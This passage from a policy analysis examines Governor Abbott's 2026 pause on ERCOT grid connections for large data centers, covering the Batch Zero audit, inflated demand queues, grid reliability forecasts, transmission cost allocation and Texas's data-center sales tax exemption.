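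ERCOT was also checking developers' technical models, which simulate how a site's equipment will behave when grid conditions change. By August 20, it had reviewed 290 models and found only about 18 percent acceptable on the first attempt. A project with a flawed model can still be real, but the low rate suggests that ERCOT could not have started a reliable study right away. Developers have 24 days to correct a model after ERCOT notifies them of a problem.

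In July, before Abbott intervened, ERCOT (2026) set up a process for projects that had missed a requirement to request an exception. It received 41 requests. It did not plan to advance 21 of them because the projects lacked a qualifying study. It was willing to consider 11, nine of which concerned the deadline for posting financial security. The PUCT makes the final decision on any exception that ERCOT supports.

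### Asking about water, noise and subsidies

The community impact review collects the information Abbott listed in his letter. It covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines that have asked for 25 MW or more and have not yet switched on, so it includes medium loads as well as the large ones in Batch Zero. An April count found 157 medium loads of these types, totaling about 8,766 MW.

ERCOT planned to analyze the answers and write a report with "key takeaways", plus a confidential version naming the projects that had not responded. It did not set a passing standard for the review. Disqualification appears in the plan only under the eligibility verification. A developer is therefore more likely to lose its place over a missing purchase order than over the amount of water it wants, although Abbott spoke publicly about water and rural neighborhoods.

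The answers will also be harder to check than a purchase order, because the water use of an unbuilt data center is a forecast by the company that wants to build it. Seely told the PUCT that ERCOT was working with a consultant on ways to verify some of the answers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Only 28 companies replied to a state survey of water and power use earlier in the year, so even unverified answers from several hundred projects would be an improvement.

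### Who had to wait

The pause hit projects like a finished 300 MW data center hardest. On August 20, ERCOT was holding 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines that had completed every step except getting approval to energize. Their combined peak demand is 6,608 MW, an average of about 390 MW each. They would take about five years to reach that total, so the pause kept far less than 6,608 MW off the grid in 2026.

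Utility Dive quotes Seely as saying that these projects would still need "some form of the verification and audit process" and would also get the community impact questions. The argument for checking before the study does not really apply to them, because ERCOT had already studied them and their demand should enter the Batch Zero model as settled. The better argument for holding them is that the state loses its leverage once a data center is running. If an owner will answer questions about water only in exchange for a connection, the state needs to ask them before it allows the connection.

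Abbott's office announced that the audit had to be complete "before any data center project moves forward", which would seem to include a 50 MW data center. ERCOT read the order more narrowly and did not pause medium loads like this one, because Batch Zero does not cover them. They can still connect through their local utilities. The owner of a 50 MW site would have to answer the community impact questions, but could start operating in the meantime.

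The pause applied to data centers of 75 MW or more, so one of 74 MW could still connect, though its effects on the neighbors would be almost identical to those of a 75 MW one. The 157 medium loads that ERCOT did not hold also add up to more demand than the 17 projects it held, although many of the medium loads may not be ready to connect for some time.

ERCOT can still approve energization for large customers that are not data centers or cryptocurrency mines. A 150 MW steel mill that had finished its studies could therefore switch on in September, while a 150 MW data center next door would have to wait. A mill that still needed the Batch Zero study would have to pass the same eligibility checks as a data center and wait for the same delayed results, even though Abbott's complaint was about data centers. It would not have to answer the community impact questions.

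A data center that generates all its own power and isn't connected to the grid can generally avoid the pause. ERCOT said in June that such sites usually fall outside its connection process, though they may have to register with the PUCT.

This way around the pause was harder to use from September 21 until November, while Abbott's order on environmental permits was holding up new gas plants. A site that stays off the grid also needs enough spare equipment to keep running when one of its generators fails.

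Many campuses want both a power plant and a grid connection, and on-site generation does not exempt them from Batch Zero. A developer can agree to a fixed limit on how much it will draw from the grid. For example, a 500 MW campus with 400 MW of its own generation might ask for a 100 MW limit, and would then need much less capacity on the power lines. But if it is a data center, it still has to pass the audit before ERCOT will switch on its supply. Other customers can agree to let ERCOT cut their power use when nearby lines are full, and the pause applies to them in the same way.

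Building next to an existing power plant raises a different issue because the plant may already supply other Texans. Senate Bill 6 lets the state ensure that such a plant remains available in a grid emergency. Vegas (2026) told a Texas House committee in the presentation *ERCOT Update* that this applies only to plants that existed before September 1, 2025. Developers that build new plants for their data centers do not face this condition, so the law gives them a reason to add generation instead of using Texas's existing supply.

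Descriptions of the order differ on whether it covers El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's territory. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, described an audit of all data centers that developers want to connect to "the state’s power grid". Abbott's office referred to data centers in ERCOT's process, but also said that no data center project could move forward until the audit was complete. Taken literally, the second statement would stop work in El Paso too.

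The narrower reading is almost certainly right. ERCOT doesn't approve connections in El Paso, as Abbott acknowledged to ABC. An Inside Climate News photograph shows Meta's site in the city under construction on August 13, ten days after the directive. The later order on environmental permits was a bigger threat to projects in El Paso, because the agency that issues those permits operates statewide.

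Data centers already running in Texas could keep running, but an owner who wanted to add 75 MW or more would have to go through ERCOT's process for large loads.

### From the September classifications to December

ERCOT aimed to issue conditional classifications by August 31, then postponed them in its *Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications* (2026) because staff needed more time to check the data. It issued them on September 3, 27 days after the original deadline. Utilities learned whether ERCOT had provisionally counted each of their projects as base load or studied load, or had left it out.

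According to ERCOT's notice, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), a project's place in Batch Zero could depend on passing the verification, correcting a technical model or getting an exception from the PUCT. A project that failed any of its conditions could lose its place. ERCOT had also found that some projects described in their paperwork as already energized did not qualify on that basis. It planned to ask the PUCT to let them apply under another category, and gave them 14 business days to send new documents.

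A developer that had applied as base load but was classed as studied load had three business days to object after its utility notified it. Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, urged them to confirm their status promptly. A developer whose objection failed had to post the studied load security or withdraw. ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026), a July presentation to state senators, had allowed up to 17 business days for the whole sequence. Developers whose projects ERCOT had excluded could use a separate dispute process.

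ERCOT published its community impact questions on September 18. By then, it was also checking whether large data centers were ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway*). The expected size of the survey had changed during the preparations. In August, Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* that the survey would cover more than 400 large and medium-sized power users, while Inside Climate News put the number at about 500 developers.

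The final number was 465 projects, and all but 32 had responded by November 5. The total is close to the sum of the 157 medium loads and roughly 300 large ones, so it probably refers to the community impact survey. It does not show how many projects can prove their sworn statements from July.

The halt on grid approvals outlasted the one on environmental permits. ERCOT planned to keep it in place until the eligibility verification was complete, and there was no known order lifting it as of December 5, 2026. Under that plan, the 17 projects at the last step were therefore still waiting four months after the directive.

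ERCOT had not released either of its two reports by that date. Nobody outside the process could say how many projects had passed the verification, how many ERCOT would disqualify, or what the answers about water and subsidies would show. ERCOT plans to file both reports on December 10, and the PUCT plans to discuss them on December 17. The August plan does not specify whether approvals can resume as soon as ERCOT files the reports or only after the commissioners meet.

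## Whether the requested demand threatens the grid

Abbott justified the August directive first of all by the state of the power grid. Argus Media quotes his warning that the growth in demand "could endanger the reliability and stability of the Texas electric grid". He did not set out the argument in steps, but it depends on four claims:

1. Developers have asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers.
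2. They will build much of what they have asked for.
3. The grid could not carry it.
4. Halting approvals reduces the danger.

The first claim is accurate. Vegas gave state senators the same figures five days before the directive. But 474 GW is the total power requested, and the other three claims are about what happens to those requests later.

### From 474 GW to 6.6 GW

Demand on the ERCOT grid reached a record 91,134 MW between 5 and 6 p.m. on July 22, 2026, according to preliminary figures from ERCOT (2026). Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* gives a slightly higher peak of 91,308 MW. The previous record, set in August 2023, was about 6 percent lower, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026).

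The queue gets much smaller at each stage of the connection process.

| Projects | Power requested | Share of the record peak |
|---|---|---|
| The whole queue in June | 474 GW | 520 percent |
| Eligible for Batch Zero in late July | about 205 GW | 225 percent |
| Eligible as base load | 65 GW | 71 percent |
| Waiting only for approval to energize | 6.6 GW | 7 percent |

More than half of the requested power was ruled out before the audit began. Vegas's presentation lists 315 projects, asking for 274 GW, that had no study good enough to enter Batch Zero. Another 47, asking for 20 GW, had not sent ERCOT a technical model by the July deadline. Together with the eligible projects, these come to nearly 500 GW. That is more than ERCOT's earlier count of 474 GW, probably because this count was made a month later. Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, had a larger share ruled out. Utility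 Dive reported that Oncor executives told analysts on a call that about 44 GW of the company's pipeline of nearly 300 GW qualified.

The 205 GW that remained is roughly what ERCOT set out to audit. It includes 114 GW that still needs a study of whether the lines can carry it, and 25 GW that ERCOT had not yet sorted. The other 65 GW is base load, which ERCOT treats as settled demand and officials consider the most likely to be built by 2032, according to *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026). If all 65 GW were added to a peak like July's, demand would reach about 156 GW. The real increase would be somewhat smaller, because base load includes some sites that are already running.

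The last row of the table is the 17 projects that the pause left waiting at the final step, counted at their full size.

Even approved projects draw much less than they asked for, at least at first. By July, ERCOT had approved large customers to use 9,456 MW. It found that their individual peaks that month added up to 4,370 MW, or 46 percent of the approved amount. Some of these sites were probably still adding servers, so the share should rise.

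Data centers also appear to have played a limited part in the record. July's peak was 9,400 MW higher than the peak of July 2025, so these customers, at 4,370 MW, could account for less than half of the rise even if they had used no power a year earlier. Data centers too old or too small for ERCOT's approval process may account for some of the rest. Mey, writing for the federal Energy Information Administration, attributes the summer's high demand partly to sustained heat.

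### The claim of a 500 percent increase

Abbott's spokesman, arguing against Trump, cited an increase of more than 500 percent in peak demand. That figure appears to come from dividing the demand in the queue by the record peak, which gives 520 percent.

Peak demand would rise that much, to about 565 GW, only if developers built every project in the queue and every project drew its maximum during the hottest hour of the summer. ERCOT's highest forecast for 2032 was 368 GW, an increase of about 300 percent, and ERCOT thought that forecast was too high.

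Abbott was more careful in his letter. He wrote only that requests came to more than five times the record peak, which is true.

### Why developers ask for more than they will build

To join the queue, a company only had to fill out an information form, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June. Developers had good reason to apply before they had money, land or a tenant, because the wait for a connection could last years and they lost very little if the project fell through.

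A developer also had reason to apply more than once. Suppose a company wants to build one 500 MW data center and is considering three towns. If it applies in all three, it adds 1,500 MW to the queue and will drop 1,000 MW when it chooses a town. Two developers competing for the same tenant also inflate the queue, because only one will get the business.

ERCOT's records fit this explanation. In April the queue held about 446 GW, and ERCOT had received no studies for 321 GW of it (ERCOT, 2026). Customers already running accounted for 5.9 GW. The queue has also grown faster than anyone could build. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that demand under study nearly tripled in 11 months, from just under 72 GW to more than 200 GW by October 2025, and that 80 of the projects requested more than 1 GW each. By comparison, the state's record peak demand took three years to rise by 5.6 GW.

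Batch Zero's financial security requirement should reduce this, since developers of the 114 GW that needs study would have to post a total of about $5.7 billion. The 205 GW could also shrink, because Vegas's figures from late July were based on which projects had studies and technical models, before ERCOT had reviewed all the application materials.

The requested demand could shrink a great deal if the data firm Enverus is right. In June, Enverus estimated that only 55 projects, totaling 21.7 GW, would get into Batch Zero (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). That is about a tenth of the demand ERCOT found eligible six weeks later. Enverus looked at 197 projects, while ERCOT found 326 eligible, which explains some of the gap but not most of it. The rest may come from Enverus's stricter view of which developers were ready.

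### What forecasters expect instead

In April ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032. Data centers made up more than 235,000 MW of the 2032 figure, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*. State rules required ERCOT to base the forecast on data that utilities had collected about prospective customers, which gave it many of the same weaknesses as the queue.

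Few people believed the result. In a statement quoted by The Texas Tribune, Vegas said that ERCOT considered it "higher than expected future load growth". Rigzone's *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak* quoted Eli Rubin, an analyst at EBW Analytics Group, who called a tripling of peak demand within three years "all but physically impossible". Rubin also mentioned forecasts of up to 98,000 MW for the summer of 2026, which were about 7,000 MW too high.

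In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT then offered the PUCT two ways to discount the forecast. The first was to find what share of the computing projects due to open by March 1, 2026 had opened, and apply that rate to later projects. ERCOT could do this because it had surveyed large customers in 2025. The second was to use the demand in Batch Zero. ERCOT preferred this because developers and utilities had examined the Batch Zero rules more closely, and because the study would lead to a plan for new lines.

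The PUCT chose Batch Zero in June and told ERCOT to use the base load figure. That is a reasonable choice, but the figure could be too low because it leaves out projects that still need study, some of which will get power before 2032. It also relies on developers' sworn statements about their progress, so it could be too high if ERCOT doesn't catch overstatements. The pause then delayed the new forecast.

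The other available forecasts are all far below the April one. In July ERCOT expected demand to double in six years (Cobler 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). ERCOT has also forecast 154 GW by 2035, 69 percent above the July record (DiGangi 2026, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*). Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy, forecast a peak of 120 GW in 2030, 32 percent above the July record.

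These forecasts disagree, and ERCOT's two are hard to reconcile, but any of them would be a big change for a grid whose record peak rose 6 percent between 2023 and 2026. This is the best defense of Abbott's worry. Even if developers built only a tenth of the queue, they would add 47 GW, more than half of Texas's record peak.

### Whether the grid could carry it

The grid handled the summer of 2026 well. Before July, ERCOT (2026) put the risk of declaring an energy emergency at less than 1 percent, even in the riskiest hour, 8 to 9 p.m. The estimate came from a model that simulates many combinations of weather, demand and equipment failures, and it accounted for wind power that South Texas lines would be unable to carry.

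The record peak did not cause an emergency. ERCOT issued two notices in July, one for a solar storm and the other because a scheduling process had not finished on time. Energy prices also stayed low, which analysts attributed partly to the growth of solar power, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026). Some hours were still tight, and ERCOT ordered 22 generating units to run at various times during the month, mostly to have more capacity available.

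Winter is harder on a grid with a lot of solar power because household demand usually peaks in the morning, when the sun is low or not yet up, and data centers draw power all night as well. *New report shows data centers could strain Texas' grid this winter* (Natario, 2025) reported that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which assesses grids across the continent, found that data centers could strain the Texas grid in the winter of 2025–26. ERCOT's own data put the chance of outages that January at 1 percent. Even that small chance is worth some expense to avoid, because the 2021 storm left more than two-thirds of Texans without power.

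These assessments covered current or imminent demand, but the outlook for 2030 and after is much worse. Wilden's *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (2026) reports Ascend's finding that more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking connection will not have matching generation by 2030. The main obstacles are a shortage of gas turbines, the years it takes to develop a power plant and delays in connecting it to the grid. KRGV's *ERCOT* (2026) likewise reports that the grid met record demand smoothly but could falter by 2032.

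At the end of July, companies had asked ERCOT to connect 457 GW of new power plants and batteries, almost as much as the data center queue. As with that queue, these are only requests, and companies are unlikely to build everything they have requested. Gas plants, which can run through the night, make up only 80 GW. Batteries make up 166 GW, and at full output they would run for about 2.4 hours on average. They can help after sunset on a summer evening, but they cannot supply a data center through a freeze that lasts several days.

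Ascend's finding supports Abbott's claim that the grid could not carry the requested demand. It also weakens his claim that developers will build much of the proposed capacity, because a data center without a power supply is unlikely to open. A shortage of generation would first delay or cancel projects. It would cause blackouts only if Texas connected data centers without enough power to serve them.

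ERCOT's assessments of future years are less useful because they depend on the disputed demand forecasts. Its main comparison of supply and demand is the Capacity, Demand and Reserves report. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) says the next edition should look less alarming than the December 2025 edition, because ERCOT will not approve all the data centers the earlier one assumed. The forecasts behind these reports counted both signed contracts and "officer letters", in which a utility executive vouches for a project that has no contract. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) lists both among its six components.

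In June the PUCT let ERCOT skip the spring edition of the report, since the new demand forecast would have delayed it until close to the December edition. It also let ERCOT skip the 2026 regional plan for power lines so that staff could work on Batch Zero. As a result, the state had no up-to-date official estimate of the size of any future shortfall when Abbott ordered the pause.

### The danger of losing demand suddenly

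Data centers also pose a risk to the grid even when there is enough power. When lightning hits a power line, the voltage nearby can drop for a fraction of a second. A data center may then switch to backup power to protect its servers. If many sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand. Its frequency rises, and power plants may shut down to avoid damage.

ERCOT told an industry working group in June that four groups of large customers in West and North Texas could together drop more than 3,200 MW of demand in a fault, about as much as 800,000 homes use. None of the groups was then drawing enough power to pass ERCOT's risk threshold, but they could if every approved site grew to its full size. By the end of July, ERCOT had recorded eight events in 2026 in which large customers failed to stay connected through a disturbance.

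This risk comes from approved sites, not speculative requests, so it will grow even if most of the queue disappears. The PUCT acted on it on July 9, almost four weeks before Abbott's letter, by approving a standard that requires large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. ERCOT needs accurate technical models to predict whether sites will do so, so the high failure rate in its first review of those models is more serious than it may seem.

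### Data centers that can cut their use

A grid needs enough plants and lines for its busiest hours, and much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. The ERCOT grid's record peak demand was 91 GW, but demand averaged about 69 GW in July and 74.5 GW in the busiest week of the summer, which ended on August 22.

If Texas connected another 10 GW of data centers that always ran at full power, total demand would reach 101 GW the next time everyone else drew 91 GW, and Texas would need more plants and lines to meet it. If the data centers instead agreed to cut back whenever other demand passed 81 GW, and to stop drawing from the grid when it reached 91 GW, the total would never go above 91 GW. In July 2025, when demand peaked at 81.7 GW, they would hardly have had to cut back.

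This example understates the difficulty, because the busiest hour is not always the riskiest. In ERCOT's estimate for July, demand peaked between 5 and 6 p.m., while the sun was still up, but the risk of a shortage was greatest between 8 and 9 p.m., when demand was lower and solar power had nearly gone. Data centers would have to respond to a shortage of supply as well as to high demand. They might need to run on backup generators for a few hours on a summer evening, but a winter storm could require days, and the generators would need fuel and would have to work in the cold.

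How much data center demand the grid can take depends heavily on whether operators will cut back their power use, and for how long. Reliable backup power reduces what a data center draws from the grid in an emergency to almost nothing, but a data center that has no backup and cannot interrupt its work will draw its full load in every emergency.

Senate Bill 6 gives Texas the legal basis for some of this, but ERCOT was still building the means to use it. In June, ERCOT reported on a control-room system for ordering large customers to reduce their power use. The first version, due to go live that month, covered only data centers built next to existing power plants. ERCOT still had to write the registration and performance rules, and expected to work on the system through the end of 2026. Batch Zero's option for customers who let ERCOT cut their use is meant to relieve congested power lines,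 and does not by itself guarantee help in a statewide shortage.

Abbott's audit includes questions for developers about on-site generation but does not require them to cut back their power use in an emergency. Such a requirement would improve grid reliability more than most of the documents ERCOT is collecting.

### Whether halting approvals made the grid safer

One objection to the pause is that Batch Zero already limited new connections to what the lines could carry, and that Abbott therefore stopped a process designed to prevent the problem he described.

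ERCOT had not yet checked developers' sworn statements, and Vegas's July presentation shows that ERCOT planned to verify only a sample of the projects. Abbott's order extended the checks to every project that had not yet switched on. Cobler reported that Gleeson told the PUCT the goal was "more certainty and confidence in the Batch Zero process".

That is a good argument for accuracy, but a weaker one for reliability than Abbott suggested. A project that nobody builds draws no power, so mistakenly including it in the study could waste money and line capacity but would not cause blackouts.

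Verifying the sworn statements does more to protect the grid in the case of the 65 GW of base load, because ERCOT gives those projects their full allocation without a new study. A developer that exaggerated its progress could get a real data center into this group, and ERCOT would then have promised it power without testing whether the lines could serve it along with its neighbors.

Neither Batch Zero nor the audit determines whether Texas will have enough power plants, the most serious problem in the outlook for 2030. A new gas plant takes years to build, and the pause had lasted four months by early December. That weakens an argument Abbott could make, that a pause gives Texas time to build more plants.

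The immediate effect of the pause on demand was small. If the 17 waiting projects grew evenly over five years, they would add about 1.3 GW in the first year, or 1.5 percent of the record peak. That could still matter during a severe freeze, since it is about as much power as 330,000 homes use. Texas could get much of the same protection by connecting the sites on condition that they switch to tested backup power in an emergency. The condition would still apply as they grew toward 6.6 GW.

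## Who pays for the power lines and the tax breaks

Abbott's first big move against data centers, in June, was about money. He wanted to keep their costs off household bills, and in August he told regulators to find out how far data centers were "paying their own way". Trump and the technology companies say they want that too. It is easy to agree on because the phrase can mean at least four things:

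- A data center pays for its own connection, meaning the line and substation that join it to the grid.
- It pays for work on the wider transmission network, such as a high-voltage line a hundred miles away that needs reinforcing to serve it.
- It pays for enough new generation to cover the power it uses.
- It pays the same taxes as other businesses.

A company could pay for its own substation while other Texans pay for the long-distance line that feeds it. It could also pay every grid cost it creates and still pay no sales tax on its servers. Masum (2026) points out in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that Abbott's audit covers public subsidies but not who pays for grid upgrades.

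### What Abbott ordered in June

In the June directive, Abbott (2026) told the PUCT to make data centers pay for "all of their electric infrastructure costs". He also told it to ensure that connecting them would reduce household bills, a demand he later repeated on ABC. He gave the PUCT until July 17 to report on its powers and until July 31 to start lowering households' transmission costs.

The letter did not explain how to divide those costs differently. Bryan Clark, a lawyer at Bracewell, told E&E News (*Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*) that the letter emphasized to the PUCT that it had to stop large customers from shifting costs to everyone else.

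Much of this was already happening before Abbott's letter, though he may have made the PUCT bolder. Large data centers were already paying part of their connection and grid costs, according to Texas Scorecard's *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs*. Senate Bill 6 had also ordered the PUCT to review whether its way of sharing transmission costs was still appropriate. PUCT staff opened that review on August 1, 2025, ten months before Abbott wrote, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). The new cost rules that the PUCT proposed in July carry out a section of the same law.

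### The regulators' answer in July

On July 24, Abbott published a summary of the regulators' response, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). Its list of actions "taken and underway" includes "requiring data centers to not only pay for transmission infrastructure built to serve them" but also help lower household bills. That description was generous, because the cost rules were still a proposal that left open whether data centers would pay directly for the wider network. The PUCT expected to finish the rules by December 2026, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*, but was not known to have adopted them as of December 5.

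The regulators asked the Legislature to require data centers to register with the state, give regulators clearer authority to set reliability requirements for data centers directly instead of through utilities, and extend a 2021 law on foreign ownership of critical infrastructure to cover them. None of these requests is about who pays, which suggests that the PUCT thought it could change how transmission costs are shared without a new law.

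Other parts of Abbott's June plan need legislation. He pledged to work to repeal data centers' sales tax exemption and to pass a law requiring them to add to the state's generating capacity. He also wanted the PUCT's cost rules written into statute. Putting them in statute matters more since the election, because Hinojosa's appointees could otherwise rewrite them.

### How Texas divides the cost of transmission

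Transmission lines carry power at high voltage from power plants to towns and big customers. Texas treats them as a shared network. NRG (2025), a power company, set out the three steps by which the cost reaches customers:

1. The state divides the cost of all the lines among the local utilities.
2. Each utility divides its share among classes of customer, such as households and large industrial sites.
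3. Customers in each class pay. Households pay by the kilowatt-hour, so their charge depends on how much power they use over the month.

The division in the first step, and at investor-owned utilities in the second, depends on a measure called four coincident peak (4CP). This is the power a group of customers draws at the moment each month when demand on the whole grid is highest, averaged over June, July, August and September. In the third step, the largest customers also pay according to their individual 4CP.

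A large customer can therefore save money by drawing less power from the grid at the four peaks. NuWatt Energy (2026), a solar installer, puts the statewide charge at $66.76 per kilowatt and the share households bear at 49 percent. At that price, a 1,000 MW data center drawing full power at all four peaks would owe about $67 million a year. If it switched to its own generators at those four moments, it would owe nothing, even though it used the lines for the rest of the year. Nobody knows in advance exactly when a monthly peak will come, so a customer has to draw less power on several hot afternoons to be sure of avoiding the peak.

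The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, calls the result "a game of avoidance". CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, defended 4CP as simple and predictable, and argued that it encourages customers to invest in using less power at peaks. Both descriptions are fair, because a customer that leaves the grid on the hottest afternoons reduces the need for new lines and plants, but somebody still has to pay for existing lines.

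### What a data center does to one household's bill

Suppose the whole network costs $5.34 billion a year and customers draw 80,000 MW at the peaks, which gives NuWatt's price of about $66.76 per kilowatt. At 250,000 homes per gigawatt, one home accounts for 4 kilowatts of the peak, so its share is about $267 a year. (Real households pay by the kilowatt-hour, so this is an average.)

If a 1,000 MW data center then connects to the grid, the household may gain or lose, depending on how much new network the data center needs and how much of it the data center pays for. Bennett and Piracci (2026), writing for the energy policy project Life:Powered, estimate that about $32 billion of planned high-voltage lines could add more than $3 billion a year to transmission charges. At that ratio, each $1 billion of lines would cost customers roughly $100 million a year.

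| The new data center | Household's yearly transmission charge | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Draws full power at the peaks and needs no new network lines | $263.74 | $3.30 less |
| Draws full power at the peaks and needs $1 billion of new lines | $268.68 | $1.64 more |
| Draws nothing at the peaks and needs $1 billion of new lines | $272.04 | $5.00 more |

If no new lines are needed, the same cost is spread over more customers and everyone pays a little less. In the second case, the data center each year pays about $67 million toward the network but adds $100 million to the network's cost. It would break even if the new lines cost about $670 million. The third case also includes a data center that never opens after the utility has built lines for it.

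A few dollars a year is small, but Texas is planning for many data centers. The $3 billion a year in Bennett and Piracci's estimate would add $150 to this household's charge if no new customers shared the cost. The household would be no worse off if new customers added about 45,000 MW of peak demand and paid today's price.

ERCOT's base load group for Batch Zero totals 65,000 MW. If all of that were new demand drawn at the peaks, the household would save about $37 a year even after paying for the lines. In July, however, the large customers ERCOT had already approved drew less than half of what they were allowed. If the base load projects did the same and paid only for what they drew, the household would pay about $36 more a year. Not all of the planned lines are for data centers. Bennett and Piracci say that some will relieve congestion caused by wind and solar power. Some of the base load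 is also already running. Still, the example shows why regulators care so much about customers who reserve power and don't use it.

### The rules the PUCT proposed

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' proposal, *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), would make large customers pay in three new ways.

The PUCT would first replace the four summer peaks with twelve, one for each month. Households use far more power in summer than in spring or fall, while a data center's use barely changes. Under the four-peak method, a neighborhood that draws 100 MW at the summer peaks and 60 MW in other months would split the cost evenly with a data center that always draws 100 MW. With twelve peaks, the neighborhood would pay 42 percent.

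Large customers would also pay a minimum charge for at least 20 years. The PUCT would base it on the customer's contracted peak demand, its highest demand in the past year, or its average demand at the twelve peaks, whichever is highest. Charges would begin as soon as the lines were ready, even if the data center had not opened. These rules are aimed at the third case in the table. A data center that stayed off the grid at every peak, or opened years late, would pay as much as one running at full power, and the household's increase would fall from $5.00 to $1.64.

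The third change would require a large customer to pay in cash, with no discount, for the line and substation that connect it to the grid. Its utility could not add those costs to other customers' rates.

The household's bill would fall below its starting level only if the data center in the example also paid for the $1 billion of network lines. The PUCT has not decided whether to require this. It asked for comments, due August 11, on whether connection costs should include network upgrades that a batch study recommends for a particular customer. This is probably the most important question left in the rulemaking for household bills. If data centers paid for all of their upgrades and also contributed to the existing network, 20,000 MW of them would cut the household's charge by about $53 a year, and Abbott's demand for lower bills would be realistic.

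The minimum charge gives data centers less reason to cut their use when the grid is short of power, because they owe the same charge either way, though they would still save on the electricity itself. The PUCT asked whether to base part of the charge on a customer's actual use when demand peaks, which would preserve some of the incentive to cut back.

While these rules were pending, the PUCT softened a related proposal on connecting large customers. The standards it adopted on September 18 dropped a non-refundable fee proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet deadlines for switching on, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, according to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026). It was separate from the refundable Batch Zero security of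 the same size.

Developers will instead pay a flat $100,000 to start a study. A project can also fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to tell ERCOT that the capacity is unused.

Dropping the fee works against the June directive because, under the July proposal, utilities would have used the money to reduce everyone's transmission charges. The longer deadline matters less if the PUCT adopts the minimum charge, since a late developer would then pay for the capacity it holds.

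### Evidence on household bills

The most specific estimate for Texas comes from REPAIR, a group of companies that sell electricity to households. It calculated that changing from four peaks to twelve would save a residential customer $16.73 a year in the areas open to competition, while using six would raise the customer's cost by $4.82. The group combined the PUCT staff's statistical estimate of how costs would shift between customer classes with 2025 transmission rates, peak demand and household meter data. REPAIR favored the change to twelve, but the PUCT staff had also concluded that it would bring a meaningful but fairly small reduction.

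That figure measures a change in the rules and gives little information about how data centers have affected bills. PBS cites a much larger figure from ICF, a consulting firm, which projected that rising electricity demand could raise monthly utility bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030. Data centers are only one source of new demand. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) also mentions growth in manufacturing.

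Grid Strategies, a consultancy, says a large new customer's effect on other people's rates depends on whether the grid has spare capacity, whether costs enter rates before the customer reaches full demand, and how regulators assign the costs. The first two factors look unfavorable for Texas, which is planning tens of billions of dollars of power lines for customers who may come late or not at all. The PUCT can still change how it assigns the costs.

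Transmission is only part of an electric bill. Data centers could also raise the price of the electricity itself if demand outgrew supply. That had not happened by the summer of 2026, and wholesale prices stayed low through the July record. But forecasters expect a shortage of generation around 2030, which would push prices up, and no rule about power lines would protect households from that increase.

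### The sales tax exemption

Texans also support data centers through the state budget. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, software, cooling systems, emergency generators and other goods they need to build and run a site. It also exempts their electricity, which only a minority of states do, according to Warner and Thornton (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

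The Texas Tribune (2026) sets out who qualifies. The Legislature created the exemption in 2013 and added a category for larger sites in 2015.

| | 2013 category | 2015 category |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 100,000 square feet | 250,000 square feet |
| Investment over five years | $200 million | $500 million |
| New jobs | 20 | 40 |
| Length of the exemption | Up to 15 years | Up to 20 years |

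The jobs in the 2013 category must pay at least 120 percent of the area's median salary. Owners in the larger category must also pay to reserve 20 MW of transmission capacity.

When the Legislature passed the exemption, fiscal analysts expected no significant effect on the budget. It cost $5.4 million in 2015. EnergyCapitalHTX reported that it cost a little over $1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, about eight times an earlier estimate of $130 million. At a tax rate of 6.25 percent, $1 billion in lost tax means about $16 billion of tax-free purchases in a year.

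Brad Reynolds, the state's chief revenue estimator, told senators that the state had underestimated the number and size of the projects, according to Texas Standard's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break* (2026). An exemption with no upper limit grows with company spending, and AI servers are expensive and soon out of date.

In 2025 the Comptroller's Office, which collects the state's taxes, forecast a loss of $3.2 billion over two years. That forecast is almost certainly too low. The state certified 59 more data centers in the first seven months of 2026 and expected about ten more each month. Reynolds said the next estimate would be "significantly higher".

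The state also knows little about whether companies meet the conditions of the exemption. They get it immediately and have five years to make the required investment and create the required jobs. By July the comptroller had audited 20 of the 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach. At least four had not created enough jobs, one was too small, and one reported that its power agreement had fallen through. The owners of those six have to pay the tax back. Twenty audits are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole program, particularly because most of the sites are new.

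### The argument over repeal

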